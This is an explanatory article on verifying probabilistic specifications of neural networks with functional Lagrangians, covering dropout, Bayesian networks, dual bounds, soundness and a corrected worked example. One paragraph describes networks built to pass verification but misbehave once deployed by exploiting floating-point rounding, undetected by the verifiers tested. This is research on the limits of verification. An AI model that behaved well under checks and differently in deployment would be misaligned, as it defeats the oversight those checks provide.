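# Functional Lagrangians for verifying probabilistic specifications of neural networks

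## What does it mean to certify a network whose behaviour is random?

The functional Lagrangian framework is a method for proving guarantees about neural networks whose output depends partly on chance. *Verifying Probabilistic Specifications with Functional Lagrangians* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), by eight researchers at DeepMind, showed how to compute a provable upper bound on a network's average behaviour that holds for every input distribution in a chosen set. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS the same year under the title *Make Sure You're Unsure*. The framework is named after Lagrange multipliers, the numbers that classical optimisation attaches to constraints, but it uses functions instead of numbers.

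The method belongs to neural network verification, a field that adapts the older practice of proving computer programs correct. Most of the field deals with networks that always return the same output for the same input.

### Layers, logits and softmax

A neural network is a function built from layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by constants (weights), adds other constants (biases) and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with nearly the smallest possible network, which computes max(0, 2x + 1). Its weight is 2, its bias is 1, and the maximum with zero is the ReLU. Practical networks chain many such layers, each with hundreds or thousands of units (neurons), whose outputs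 are called activations.

A classifier is a network that assigns a label to its input, for instance one of ten digits to a small image. Its last layer produces one number per label, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits $y_1, \dots, y_n$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(y)_i = \frac{\exp(y_i)}{\sum_{k} \exp(y_k)}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier picks the label with the largest value, and users commonly read that value as the network's confidence.

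### Proof over a whole set of inputs

Classifiers can fail on inputs that look harmless. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's account of its verification research, describes a sloth photograph that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, the same classifier is more than 99% confident that the image shows a race car. Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because there are far too many possible small changes to an image to test them all.

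Verification aims to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given set. The exact statement of the property is called a specification. The most studied property is robustness, which means that every input within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a given image receives the same label as that image. Verification cannot prove the broader claim that a network recognises cats correctly because, as Albarghouthi points out, nobody can define that task mathematically.

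Suppose the right label is $i$. A violation occurs if some nearby input gives another label $j$ a higher logit, so one can look for the maximum of $y_j - y_i$ over all permitted inputs. If that maximum is at most zero, label $j$ never has a higher logit than $i$. Finding the maximum exactly is very hard, but proving an upper bound that is at most zero is enough. Much of verification therefore consists of computing upper bounds on the worst-case violation.

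A toy network shows how this works and how it can fall short. The input $x$ lies between −1 and 1. One neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum minus 1.5. The specification requires the output to be at most 0. Since the two neurons add up to the absolute value of $x$, the output never exceeds −0.5 and the specification holds. Bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2, and the output is at most 0.5. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it ignores that the two neurons can never both reach 1. If the network had subtracted 2.5 instead, the same calculation would have given an upper bound of −0.5 and proved the specification.

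*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verification method as sound if every property it certifies is true, and as complete if it certifies every property that is true. Bound propagation is sound but incomplete. Certifying a network whenever an attack fails to find a counterexample is complete but unsound, because it passes every robust network but also some fragile ones. Safety requires soundness rather than completeness, because an unsound method can give false assurances, whereas an incomplete one only wastes effort.

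Complete methods exist for networks with ReLUs, but in principle they must consider every combination of neurons being on or off, up to $2^n$ for a network with $n$ ReLUs. The problem is NP-complete, which *E-Globe* (2026) gives as the reason that complete verifiers scale poorly to large networks. Much remains to be done even without randomness, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verification "remains an open problem". The largest image classifier in that competition has 138 million parameters. Each of the competition's 3,618 test instances pairs a network with a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The conditions concern individual inputs and outputs, not distributions over them.

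Such a proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. Computers round, so a result can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, for example, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can come out as 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ comes out as 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences to behave well during verification but badly once deployed, and none of the verifiers they tested detected this. The caveat applies to the functional Lagrangian framework as much as to competing methods.

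### Where the randomness comes from

Some networks are random by design, usually to give a more reliable measure of confidence than softmax values do. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) uses a sketch to show how a network can extrapolate to a point far from its training data and assign one class a probability of 1 there without justification. Averaging the predictions of several plausible networks partly fixes this. If half of them favour label A over label B by 10 logits at such a point and the other half favour B by 10, each network alone reports a confidence above 0.9999, but the average is 0.5, which is the sensible answer.

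A Bayesian neural network (BNN) builds this averaging in. Its weights follow a probability distribution, often a separate Gaussian (bell curve) for each weight with its own mean and spread, and its prediction is an average over weights sampled from that distribution. This gives it twice as many parameters as an ordinary network of the same size and makes training slower.

Gal and Ghahramani proposed MC dropout as a less computationally demanding alternative. Dropout is a training technique in which a random selection of neurons (the dropout mask) outputs zero on each pass through the network, which discourages the network from memorising its data. Gal and Ghahramani kept dropout on at prediction time, ran the same input through the network many times and averaged the results. The spread of the outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty, and networks already trained with dropout need no change.

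Chance can also enter from outside. A perfectly deterministic network behaves randomly if a camera or another sensor adds noise to what it receives.

A network whose behaviour is random can offer a useful guarantee on average even if some random draws violate the property, so requiring the property to hold for every input and every draw is too strict. Take a classifier with two labels and ten neurons in its last hidden layer, each of which drops out with probability one half. Every neuron that stays on adds 1 to the right label's lead in logits, and the bias subtracts 2. Five neurons stay on in a typical pass, for a lead of 3. Averaged over all 1,024 equally likely masks, the right label gets a probability of 0.898. If an attacker can alter the image to cut the lead by up to 0.5, the average can fall as low as 0.856. The right label therefore still averages more than 0.85 for every permitted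 image.

A verifier that assumes the worst mask must assume that all ten neurons drop out together. The lead is then −2.5 and the right label's probability is 0.076, so the verifier cannot even establish that the classifier prefers the right answer. This mask occurs on average once in 1,024 passes. In realistic networks the worst case is far less likely. The CIFAR image classifiers that Berrada and colleagues verified apply dropout to a layer of 128 neurons at a rate of 0.2. The chance that all 128 drop out, leaving logits that do not depend on the image, is about 3 in $10^{90}$.

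Gaussian weights are especially hard for worst-case reasoning because they are unbounded, so the worst draw can be arbitrarily bad. Truncating them at three standard deviations gives a finite worst case, but it can still be far from typical behaviour. For example, suppose a label's lead is the sum of 100 independent weights, each with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. The lead then has mean 10 and standard deviation about 1. The worst case is a lead of −20, with every weight at its lower cut-off of −0.2 at once, because worst-case reasoning cannot use the fact that independent deviations mostly cancel.

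### The 2018 precursor

DeepMind researchers had run into this difficulty three years before the framework appeared. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, a workshop paper, warned that worst-case verification over the random parts of a model would probably give "meaningless or trivial results". Their models take an ordinary input $x$ and a random vector $z$ with a Gaussian distribution (a latent variable), and produce an output $f(x, z)$. Instead of demanding that a property always hold, they demanded that it fail rarely:

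$$\mathbb{P}\left(c^T f(x,z) + d \ge 0\right) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

Here $c$ and $d$ encode the undesirable outcome, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs of interest, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated failure rate, not the size of a perturbation.

Their proof uses a box that contains nearly all of the probability of $z$. Inside the box, Lagrangian duality yields a linear function of $z$ that lies above $c^T f(x,z) + d$ for every permitted $x$. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so the probability that it exceeds zero has an exact formula. Adding the probability that $z$ falls outside the box gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

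Dvijotham and colleagues tried this on one small neural process, a model that learns a distribution over functions. They trained it on cumulative distribution functions, which are curves that never fall. They then set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 and, for each input window of width 0.02, computed limits that the model's output stays within with a probability of at least 99%. The limits rose with the input, as they should. This was a demonstration, and they did not compare the method with any other.

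The earlier paper allowed randomness only at the first layer, so it could not handle Bayesian networks with random weights throughout. The input $x$ could be any fixed point in a set, but it could not itself be random. The 2021 paper, which had Dvijotham as one of three equal lead contributors, lifted both restrictions.

### The formal definition

Berrada and colleagues describe a network $\phi$ as a chain of layers, each of which may be random, meaning that its output follows a probability distribution that depends on the activations entering it. They assume that the randomness in each layer is independent of the randomness in the others. If the input follows a distribution $p_0$, so does the output, with its own distribution, which they write as $\phi(p_0)$.

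The specification needs two more ingredients. One is a set $\mathcal{P}_0$ of input distributions, which describes everything the network might face. The other is a rule $\psi$ that turns an output distribution into a single number, positive if the distribution is unacceptable. The probabilistic verification problem is to check that

$$\psi(\phi(p_0)) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } p_0 \in \mathcal{P}_0$$

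As in the deterministic case, the question is whether a maximum is at most zero. Here the maximum is the largest value of $\psi(\phi(p_0))$ over all $p_0$ in the set, which Berrada and colleagues call OPT. The functional Lagrangian is a way to compute upper bounds on OPT, and any such bound that is at most zero proves that the specification holds.

The definition separates worst-case reasoning from averaging. Anything an adversary controls or the engineer does not know goes into the choice of $p_0$, and the guarantee must hold for the worst choice. Anything truly random goes inside $\phi$ and $p_0$, and $\psi$ may average over it. In the dropout example, the attacker knows the masks' exact distribution when choosing the image but cannot choose the mask.

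The definition reduces to ordinary verification, a statement about all inputs in a set, when the network is deterministic and $\mathcal{P}_0$ contains only point distributions $\delta_x$, each of which always yields the point $x$. The definition also covers the 2018 specification, where the inputs are point distributions and $\psi$ is the probability of the bad outcome minus $\epsilon$.

In the experiments, $\psi$ always involves the expected softmax, which is the vector of class probabilities averaged over the network's randomness. Averaging the logits can give a different prediction. Suppose there are two labels, and nine forward passes in ten favour the right one by 1 logit while the tenth favours the wrong one by 20. The right label's average lead is −1.1 logits, so averaging the logits predicts the wrong label, but the average softmax gives the right label a probability of 0.66. Softmax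 values lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much one extreme pass can change the average.

A deployed system estimates the expected softmax by averaging a finite number of passes, so its answer varies around the quantity that the certificate covers. With 1,000 passes, a standard inequality shows that the chance of a given label's average lying more than 0.05 from the true expectation is at most about 1.4%. With only ten passes, the same inequality gives no useful bound at that precision.

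### Specifications that fit the definition

Robust classification is the familiar property, restated for a random network. The input set contains the point distributions around a nominal image, $\mathcal{P}_0 = \{\delta_x : \|x - x_{\text{nom}}\| \le \epsilon\}$. If $i$ is the true label, the requirement for every other label $j$ is

$$\psi_j(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\text{softmax}(y)_j - \text{softmax}(y)_i\right] \le 0$$

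where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over logits $y$ with distribution $p$. With ten labels this makes nine inequalities, and the network is robust at this image if all nine hold. Berrada and colleagues printed the formula with the two labels exchanged, which would demand that the true label lose.

A different specification concerns inputs on which the network ought to be unsure. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind absent from the training data, such as a handwritten letter shown to a classifier of digits. No label is right, so the desirable behaviour is low confidence in all of them, and an adversary should not be able to raise that confidence by altering the image slightly. With $\mathcal{P}_0 = \{\delta_x : \|x - x_{\text{ood}}\| \le \epsilon\}$, the requirement for every label $i$ is

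$$\psi_i(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\text{softmax}(y)_i\right] - p_{\max} \le 0$$

The threshold $p_{\max}$ is the highest confidence that the user will tolerate. With ten classes, no network can meet a threshold below 0.1, because the largest of ten probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 0.1. A user can also look for the smallest threshold that the method can prove for a given image. These per-image thresholds are used to compute the guaranteed AUC, which measures how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs under attack.

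In both of these specifications the input is a fixed point that an adversary chooses. The distributionally robust version replaces the adversary with noise of a partly unknown kind. Each input distribution in the set is that of $x_{\text{ood}} + \omega$, where the noise $\omega$ follows some distribution from a family $\mathcal{P}_{\text{noise}}$:

$$\mathcal{P}_0 = \{x_{\text{ood}} + \omega : \omega \sim p,\ p \in \mathcal{P}_{\text{noise}}\}$$

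The formula for $\psi_i$ stays the same, but its average now runs over the noise as well. The family might contain every distribution that keeps the noise's size and spread within given limits. This suits an engineer who knows the maximum size and rough spread of a sensor's errors but not their exact distribution.

Averaging over the noise makes this a weaker requirement than robustness against every point in the same range, and sometimes a more reasonable one. Suppose the network always gives its top confidence to the same label, with a value of 0.95 in a small region of inputs near $x_{\text{ood}}$ and 0.2 everywhere else, and the threshold is 0.5. The adversarial specification fails because an attacker can choose an input in that region. The distributional one holds as long as no distribution in the family puts more than 40% of its probability there. The certificate's practical value depends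 on the family, since it does not apply if the real noise follows a distribution outside it. Berrada and colleagues warn that a poor model of the uncertainty can lead people to overestimate a system's reliability, with potentially catastrophic results.

Two further specifications show how much the definition can express. One requires that a network's uncertainty grow with the noise in its input. It measures uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. If one noise distribution has at least as much variance as another in every pixel, the expected entropy of the predictions under it should be at least as high. This compares two runs of the network, but the definition covers only one. To fit the definition, the specification uses a double network that applies $\phi$ to two noisy copies of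 the same image, and lets $\mathcal{P}_0$ contain pairs of noise distributions.

The other specification concerns variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE compresses an input into a probability distribution over short codes, draws one code at random and reconstructs the input from it. The specification requires that, for every input $s$ in a neighbourhood of a given one, the squared distance between $s$ and its reconstruction, averaged over the random code, stay below a threshold $\tau$. Earlier work from DeepMind had certified the reconstruction only for codes near the mean of that distribution. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) lists VAEs among the models that the framework can handle. The framework's definition does cover them, but Berrada and colleagues tested neither the VAE specification nor the one on growing uncertainty.

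## How do functional multipliers give a guaranteed bound?

The functional Lagrangian computes an upper bound on OPT, the worst-case violation, by allowing each layer's input to differ from the previous layer's output and adding a penalty for the mismatch. Earlier methods for verifying networks without randomness used the same idea with numbers as the penalty rates. The February 2021 version of the paper by Berrada and colleagues starts from that simpler case.

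### Ordinary Lagrangian relaxation

A deterministic network is a chain $x_{k+1} = h_k(x_k)$ that runs from the input $x_0$ to the output $x_K$. The aim is to bound the violation $c^T x_K + d$, for instance a wrong label's lead in logits. One can treat the activations of every layer as free variables and tie them together with one constraint per layer:

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_K} \; c^T x_K + d \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = h_k(x_k) \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

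The input $x_0$ ranges over the permitted inputs. Each later $x_k$ ranges over a box $\mathcal{X}_k$ defined by the activation bounds, which are the lower and upper limits that a verifier computes beforehand for each neuron.

The constraints make this problem hard. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, dropped them and added a penalty term for each. Up to notation, their relaxed problem is

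$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_K} \; c^T x_K + d - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \theta_{k+1}^T \left( x_{k+1} - h_k(x_k) \right)$$

Each $\theta_{k+1}$ is a vector of Lagrange multipliers with one number per neuron.

The maximum of the relaxed problem is at least as large as the true worst case for any choice of multipliers. A genuine run of the network satisfies every constraint, so its penalties are all zero and its value in the relaxed problem is its true violation. The relaxed problem also includes many impossible runs, which can raise the maximum but not lower it. This bound is called weak duality. Many optimisation guarantees fail on nonconvex problems, including those that neural networks lead to, but Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization* that weak duality holds for convex and nonconvex problems alike.

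The relaxed problem is also much easier because it separates by layer. The activations $x_k$ of a middle layer now appear only in $\theta_{k+1}^T h_k(x_k) - \theta_k^T x_k$, which a verifier can maximise without considering any other layer. Dvijotham and colleagues split every layer into a linear and a nonlinear part. For the linear part, the verifier sets each neuron to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. For the nonlinear part, it handles one neuron at a time, and a formula gives the maximum for ReLU and other common functions.

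The bound is a convex function of the multipliers, so a computer can lower it step by step without getting stuck in a local minimum. The computer can stop at any step, because every set of multipliers along the way gives a valid bound.

The toy network from the previous section, which outputs $h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$ with $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x)$, shows the effect. With multipliers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ the relaxed bound is

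$$\max_{h \in [0,1]^2} \left[ (1-\theta_1) h_1 + (1-\theta_2) h_2 \right] + \max_{x \in [-1,1]} \left[ \theta_1 \text{ReLU}(x) + \theta_2 \text{ReLU}(-x) \right] - 1.5$$

If both multipliers are 0, the bound is 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, the same as from bound propagation. If both are 1, the penalty cancels any gain from raising $h_1$ and $h_2$ together in the relaxed problem. The bound is then 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is exact and proves the specification.

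### From numbers to functions

The penalty for one layer, $\theta_{k+1}^T x_{k+1} - \theta_{k+1}^T h_k(x_k)$, is the difference between the values of a linear function at two points. Nothing in the weak duality argument needs that function to be linear. One can take any function $\lambda_{k+1}$ that turns a vector of activations into a number, and use the penalty

$$\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) - \lambda_{k+1}(h_k(x_k))$$

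When the network is actually run, the two points are the same, so the penalty is zero for every choice of function. The relaxed maximum is therefore still an upper bound, and it still splits into one maximization per layer. Ordinary multipliers are the special case $\lambda_{k+1}(x) = \theta_{k+1}^T x$.

The extra freedom can matter a great deal even without randomness. Consider a network that copies its input $x$, between −1 and 1, into two neurons $z_1$ and $z_2$ and then outputs $|z_1 - z_2|$. The output is always 0. A verifier that knows only that each neuron lies between −1 and 1 must allow for an output of 2. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the pair $z$, the relaxed bound is

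$$\max_{z \in [-1,1]^2} \left[ |z_1 - z_2| - \lambda(z) \right] + \max_{x \in [-1,1]} \lambda(x, x)$$

No linear multiplier gives a bound below 2. For $\lambda(z) = \theta_1 z_1 + \theta_2 z_2$, the first bracket equals $2 - (\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ at $(1, -1)$ and $2 + (\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ at $(-1, 1)$. One of these values is at least 2, and the maximum of the other bracket, $|\theta_1 + \theta_2|$, is at least 0. The quadratic multiplier $\lambda(z) = 10(z_1 - z_2)^2$ lowers the bound to 0.025, and $\lambda(z) = |z_1 - z_2|$ lowers it to 0.

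### Constraints between distributions

If a layer is random, the activations $x_k$ no longer determine $x_{k+1}$. They determine only its distribution, which Berrada and colleagues write as $\pi_k(y|x)$, the probability (or density) that the layer outputs $y$ when it receives $x$. So they change the variables of the problem from activations to distributions of activations, $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_K$. The constraint that links two layers becomes

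$$p_{k+1}(y) = \int_{\mathcal{X}_k} \pi_k(y|x)\, p_k(x)\, dx \quad \text{for every } y \in \mathcal{X}_{k+1}$$

The probability of an output $y$ is the sum, over every possible input $x$, of the probability of $x$ times the probability that $x$ leads to $y$.

This is one equation for every possible value $y$, so a layer with continuous activations has infinitely many constraints. Lagrange's method attaches a number $\lambda_{k+1}(y)$ to each constraint, so the multiplier is a function of $y$. Functional multipliers were an optional generalisation in the deterministic case, but here they follow from the standard method.

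The new constraints are also linear in the distributions, even if the layers contain ReLUs or other nonlinear functions. The drawback is that the unknowns are now distributions instead of vectors.

Adding up the penalties over all $y$ gives

$$-\int \lambda_{k+1}(y)\, p_{k+1}(y)\, dy + \iint \lambda_{k+1}(y)\, \pi_k(y|x)\, p_k(x)\, dx\, dy$$

Both terms are averages of $\lambda_{k+1}$. One is taken under $p_{k+1}$, the distribution chosen for layer $k+1$ in the relaxed problem, and the other under the distribution the network would produce at that layer if layer $k$ had distribution $p_k$. If the two distributions are the same, the penalty is zero for every function $\lambda_{k+1}$.

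The shape of the multiplier function determines which differences between distributions are penalised. A linear function has the same average under any two distributions with the same mean, so a linear multiplier enforces agreement of the means only. A quadratic multiplier can also penalise mismatched variances and correlations.

### One inner problem per layer

The relaxed objective is $\psi(p_K)$ plus the penalties of all the layers. Sorting the terms by the distribution they involve, and maximising over each distribution separately, gives the dual bound

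$$g(\lambda) = \max_{p_K} \left( \psi(p_K) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_K}[\lambda_K(x)] \right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}_k} \left( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k(x)}[\lambda_{k+1}(y)] - \lambda_k(x) \right) + \max_{p_0 \in \mathcal{P}_0} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(x)}[\lambda_1(y)]$$

Each maximum in this formula is an inner problem.

The relaxed problem searches over whole distributions $p_k$, but the problems in the middle sum can search over single points $x$ and reach the same maximum. Let $f_k(x)$ be the expression in the bracket. After the sorting, $p_k$ enters the objective only through the average of $f_k(x)$ under $p_k$. This average never exceeds the largest value of $f_k$, and a distribution that puts all its probability on the point where $f_k$ is largest attains that value.

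The expression $f_k$ averages over the layer's own randomness. In a network with dropout, the method takes the worst case over the activations that enter the layer but averages over all the masks, so it avoids the pessimism of verifiers that assume the worst mask.

The input problem reduces to a search over points only for some choices of $\mathcal{P}_0$. For robustness against an adversary who picks one image, $\mathcal{P}_0$ contains only point distributions, so the verifier searches over images. For sensor noise with a prescribed mean and spread, $\mathcal{P}_0$ excludes point distributions, so the verifier has to search over distributions.

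The output problem depends on $\psi$. If $\psi$ is an average of some function $c$ of the logits, as in every specification that Berrada and colleagues tested, the argument for the middle layers applies again and the problem becomes

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}_K} \left[ c(x) - \lambda_K(x) \right]$$

A specification on the variance of the output is not an average of this kind, so it would still need a search over distributions.

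The paper is inconsistent about which distributions $p_K$ may range over. The main text restricts them to $\phi(\mathcal{P}_0)$, the output distributions the network can produce, while the proof in the appendix allows every distribution on the box $\mathcal{X}_K$. Both choices give a valid upper bound, but only the wider set is practical, since describing $\phi(\mathcal{P}_0)$ exactly would amount to solving the original problem.

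### Why the bound is always valid

Berrada and colleagues derive soundness from weak duality, but a direct check takes only a few lines. Pick any input distribution $p_0$ in $\mathcal{P}_0$, and let $p_1, \dots, p_K$ be the distributions that the network really produces from it. Abbreviate the average of $\lambda_k$ under $p_k$ as $m_k$. Then

$$\psi(p_K) = \left[ \psi(p_K) - m_K \right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left[ m_{k+1} - m_k \right] + m_1$$

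because every $m_k$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Since the distributions are genuine, $m_{k+1}$ is also the average that one gets by drawing $x$ from $p_k$ and then $y$ from $\pi_k(x)$. This turns each term on the right into the quantity that the matching inner problem maximises:

- The first bracket is the objective of the output problem, evaluated at the true $p_K$.
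- Each bracket in the sum is the average of $f_k(x)$ under the true $p_k$, so it is at most the maximum of $f_k$ over the box.
- The last term, $m_1$, is the objective of the input problem at $p_0$.

The right-hand side is therefore at most $g(\lambda)$, and so is $\psi(\phi(p_0))$. As $p_0$ was arbitrary, $g(\lambda) \ge \text{OPT}$.

The bound holds for any multiplier functions whose averages exist, even if they are not linear or convex. A poor choice makes the bound looser but never false, so one can search for good multipliers by any method, including trial and error. If $g(\lambda)$ is above zero, the result neither proves nor disproves the specification.

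Mistakes in solving the inner problems can still produce a false certificate. The verifier must compute the averages correctly and either find the exact maxima or overestimate them. If a search stops at a local maximum below the global one, it returns too small a value, and the sum may then fall below OPT.

### What the proof assumes about the network

The middle step of the proof requires the true activations to lie inside the boxes. Berrada and colleagues make two assumptions to ensure this. All input distributions in $\mathcal{P}_0$ must have their support inside a box $\mathcal{X}_0$, and a layer that receives activations in $\mathcal{X}_k$ must return activations in $\mathcal{X}_{k+1}$ with probability 1. The condition on inputs is mild, because pixel values are bounded. Dropout satisfies the condition on layers, because each neuron either keeps its value or becomes zero. A Bayesian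 network with Gaussian weights violates it because the weights are unbounded.

The method is unsound if the boxes are too small, because the network could then reach activations that the inner problems don't cover. With unbounded boxes the proof would still be correct, but most of the maxima would be infinite.

Berrada and colleagues truncate the Gaussian weights in their experiments, but they mention that it is enough for the activations to stay inside the boxes with high probability. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* uses this weaker condition for variational autoencoders. Its training method, CIVET, picks a box of codes that contains at least a chosen share of the probability for every permitted input, and bounds the reconstruction error over that box. The set of all codes always contains enough probability, but the error over it may have no finite bound, so the method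 has to assume that a bounded box with the required share exists.

For an expected softmax, such a condition adds to the bound the probability that a pass through the real network leaves the boxes. A certificate for a modified network that redraws any layer output outside its box holds for the real network once this probability is added, because a softmax value can change by at most 1.

The method also assumes that the layers' random draws are independent. For example, let $w$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a network multiply the input 1 by $w$ in one layer and by the same $w$ in the next. The output is always $w^2 = 1$. The constraint between $p_1$ and $p_2$ treats the two draws as separate, which makes the output +1 or −1 with equal probability and its average 0. A verifier that used this constraint could "prove" the false claim that the average output is at most 0.5. Standard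 Bayesian networks and dropout networks satisfy the assumption because they draw separately for each layer, but a recurrent network that reuses one draw of its weights at every step violates it.

### A worked example, corrected

Berrada and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a small problem that contains both a set of input distributions and a random layer. The input $X_0$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and lies between −1 and 1. The layer draws $X_1$ from a normal distribution with location $X_0^2$ and scale 1, truncated to the interval from 0 to 1. The goal is an upper bound on the average of $e^{-X_1}$. With a single layer there are no middle problems, and the dual bound is

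$$\max_{x \in [0,1]} \left[ e^{-x} - \lambda(x) \right] + \max_{p_0 \in \mathcal{P}_0} \mathbb{E}[\lambda(X_1)]$$

Without a multiplier, the bound depends only on the range of $X_1$ and equals $e^0 = 1$. Berrada and colleagues report a bound of about 0.37 with a linear multiplier. That number cannot be right, because $e^{-x}$ is at least $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ on the interval from 0 to 1, so its average can only be that low if $X_1$ always equals 1.

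The exact answer is within reach because the input set is smaller than it looks. $X_0^2$ never exceeds 1, and with mean 0 and variance 1 its average is exactly 1, so it must always equal 1. The input is therefore −1 or 1 with equal odds, and $\mathcal{P}_0$ contains only this distribution. The density of $X_1$ is proportional to $e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$ between 0 and 1, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-X_1}] = \frac{\int_0^1 e^{-x}\, e^{-(x-1)^2/2}\, dx}{\int_0^1 e^{-(x-1)^2/2}\, dx} = \frac{e^{-1/2} \int_0^1 e^{-x^2/2}\, dx}{\int_0^1 e^{-x^2/2}\, dx} = e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$$

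The exponents in the numerator add up to $-x^2/2 - 1/2$, and substituting $1 - x$ for $x$ in the denominator makes the two integrals equal.

The mistake lies in the step that evaluates the average of $\theta X_1$. The paper replaces it with $\theta X_0^2$, as if the mean of the truncated distribution were its location. That is true of a normal distribution on the whole line. Here the truncation removes everything above 1, so the mean must be lower. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density and $\Phi$ for its cumulative distribution function, the mean is

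$$\mathbb{E}[X_1] = 1 - \frac{\varphi(0) - \varphi(1)}{\Phi(0) - \Phi(-1)} = 1 - \frac{0.3989 - 0.2420}{0.3413} \approx 0.540$$

Let $\lambda(x) = \theta x$, with the correct mean. The function $e^{-x} - \theta x$ is convex, so its maximum is at one end of the interval. It is 1 at $x = 0$ and $e^{-1} - \theta$ at $x = 1$. These are equal at $\theta = e^{-1} - 1 \approx -0.632$, which gives a bound of 1 − 0.632 × 0.540 = 0.659. This is the lowest bound a linear multiplier can give, because a larger $\theta$ leaves the maximum at 1 and raises the average of $\theta X_1$, while a smaller $\theta$ raises the maximum by more than it lowers the average.

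With a quadratic multiplier, the bound also depends on the average of $X_1^2$, which is 0.371. The best quadratic multiplier is close to $-0.943x + 0.320x^2$. With these coefficients, $1 + \lambda(x)$ equals $e^{-x}$ at 0, almost touches it near 0.69 and stays above it elsewhere on the interval. The bound is 1 − 0.943 × 0.540 + 0.320 × 0.371 = 0.609.

| Multiplier $\lambda(x)$ | Maximum of $e^{-x} - \lambda(x)$ | Average of $\lambda(X_1)$ | Bound |
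|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $-0.632x$ | 1 | −0.341 | 0.659 |
| $-0.943x + 0.320x^2$ | 1 | −0.391 | 0.609 |
| $e^{-x}$ | 0 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

The last row uses the function under study as its own multiplier, which makes the bound exact.

The slip does not affect the theorem, but in a real certificate it would have given a user a false guarantee that the average of $e^{-X_1}$ stays below 0.5. The method is sound only if the averages in the inner problems are correct.

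The example's input set has a single member, so it doesn't test the worst-case part of the method. If we drop the condition on the variance and keep only the mean of 0, the input problem has to maximize over more than one member. The location $X_0^2$ can then be anything from 0 to 1, so the mean of $X_1$ ranges from 0.460 to 0.540. The average of the multiplier $-0.632x$ is largest when that mean is smallest, which happens when $X_0$ is always 0. The bound becomes 1 − 0.632 × 0.460 = 0.709, compared with a true worst case of 0.656.

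### How much a linear multiplier can see

The quadratic multiplier improved on the linear one by only 0.05 in this example, but the difference can be far larger in networks with many random weights. Berrada and colleagues consider layers of the form $W s(x) + b$, where $s$ is a function such as ReLU and the weights $W$ and biases $b$ are random. The average of a linear function of this output depends only on the average weights and biases. If all the multipliers are linear, the dual bound therefore depends on the network's randomness only through those averages and the activation bounds. The same certificate would hold for any other random network with the same averages and activation bounds, however widely its outputs vary within those bounds.

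The earlier example with 100 truncated Gaussian weights shows how loose this can make the bound. Suppose the right label has only one rival, and its lead over that rival has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 1 but can lie anywhere from −20 to 40. When the lead is $y$, the rival's probability is $1/(1 + e^y)$, and we want to bound the average of this probability. A verifier that uses only the worst draw, $y = -20$, gets a bound of almost 1.

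The best linear multiplier gives a bound of 0.67. It cannot rule out a lead of about −3.75 with probability 0.69 and 40 otherwise, because that distribution has the right mean and range. Since the bound is above one half, it does not even show that the right label wins on average. The best quadratic multiplier also takes the variance into account, which lowers the bound to about 0.006. The true value is about 0.00007.

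## When is the bound exact, and how does the method relate to earlier duals?

In the example with 100 random weights, even the best quadratic multiplier left a gap between the bound and the true value. If the specification is an average of a function of the logits, some choice of multipliers always makes the bound exact. This is the second half of Berrada and colleagues' main theorem, and their proof gives the multipliers explicitly.

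### The optimal multipliers

Write the specification as $\psi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[c(y)]$. For robust classification, $c(y)$ is the probability of a wrong label minus that of the right one. The optimal multipliers start from $c$ at the output and work backwards:

$$\lambda_K^*(x) = c(x), \qquad \lambda_k^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k(x)}[\lambda_{k+1}^*(y)] \quad \text{for } k = K-1, \dots, 1$$

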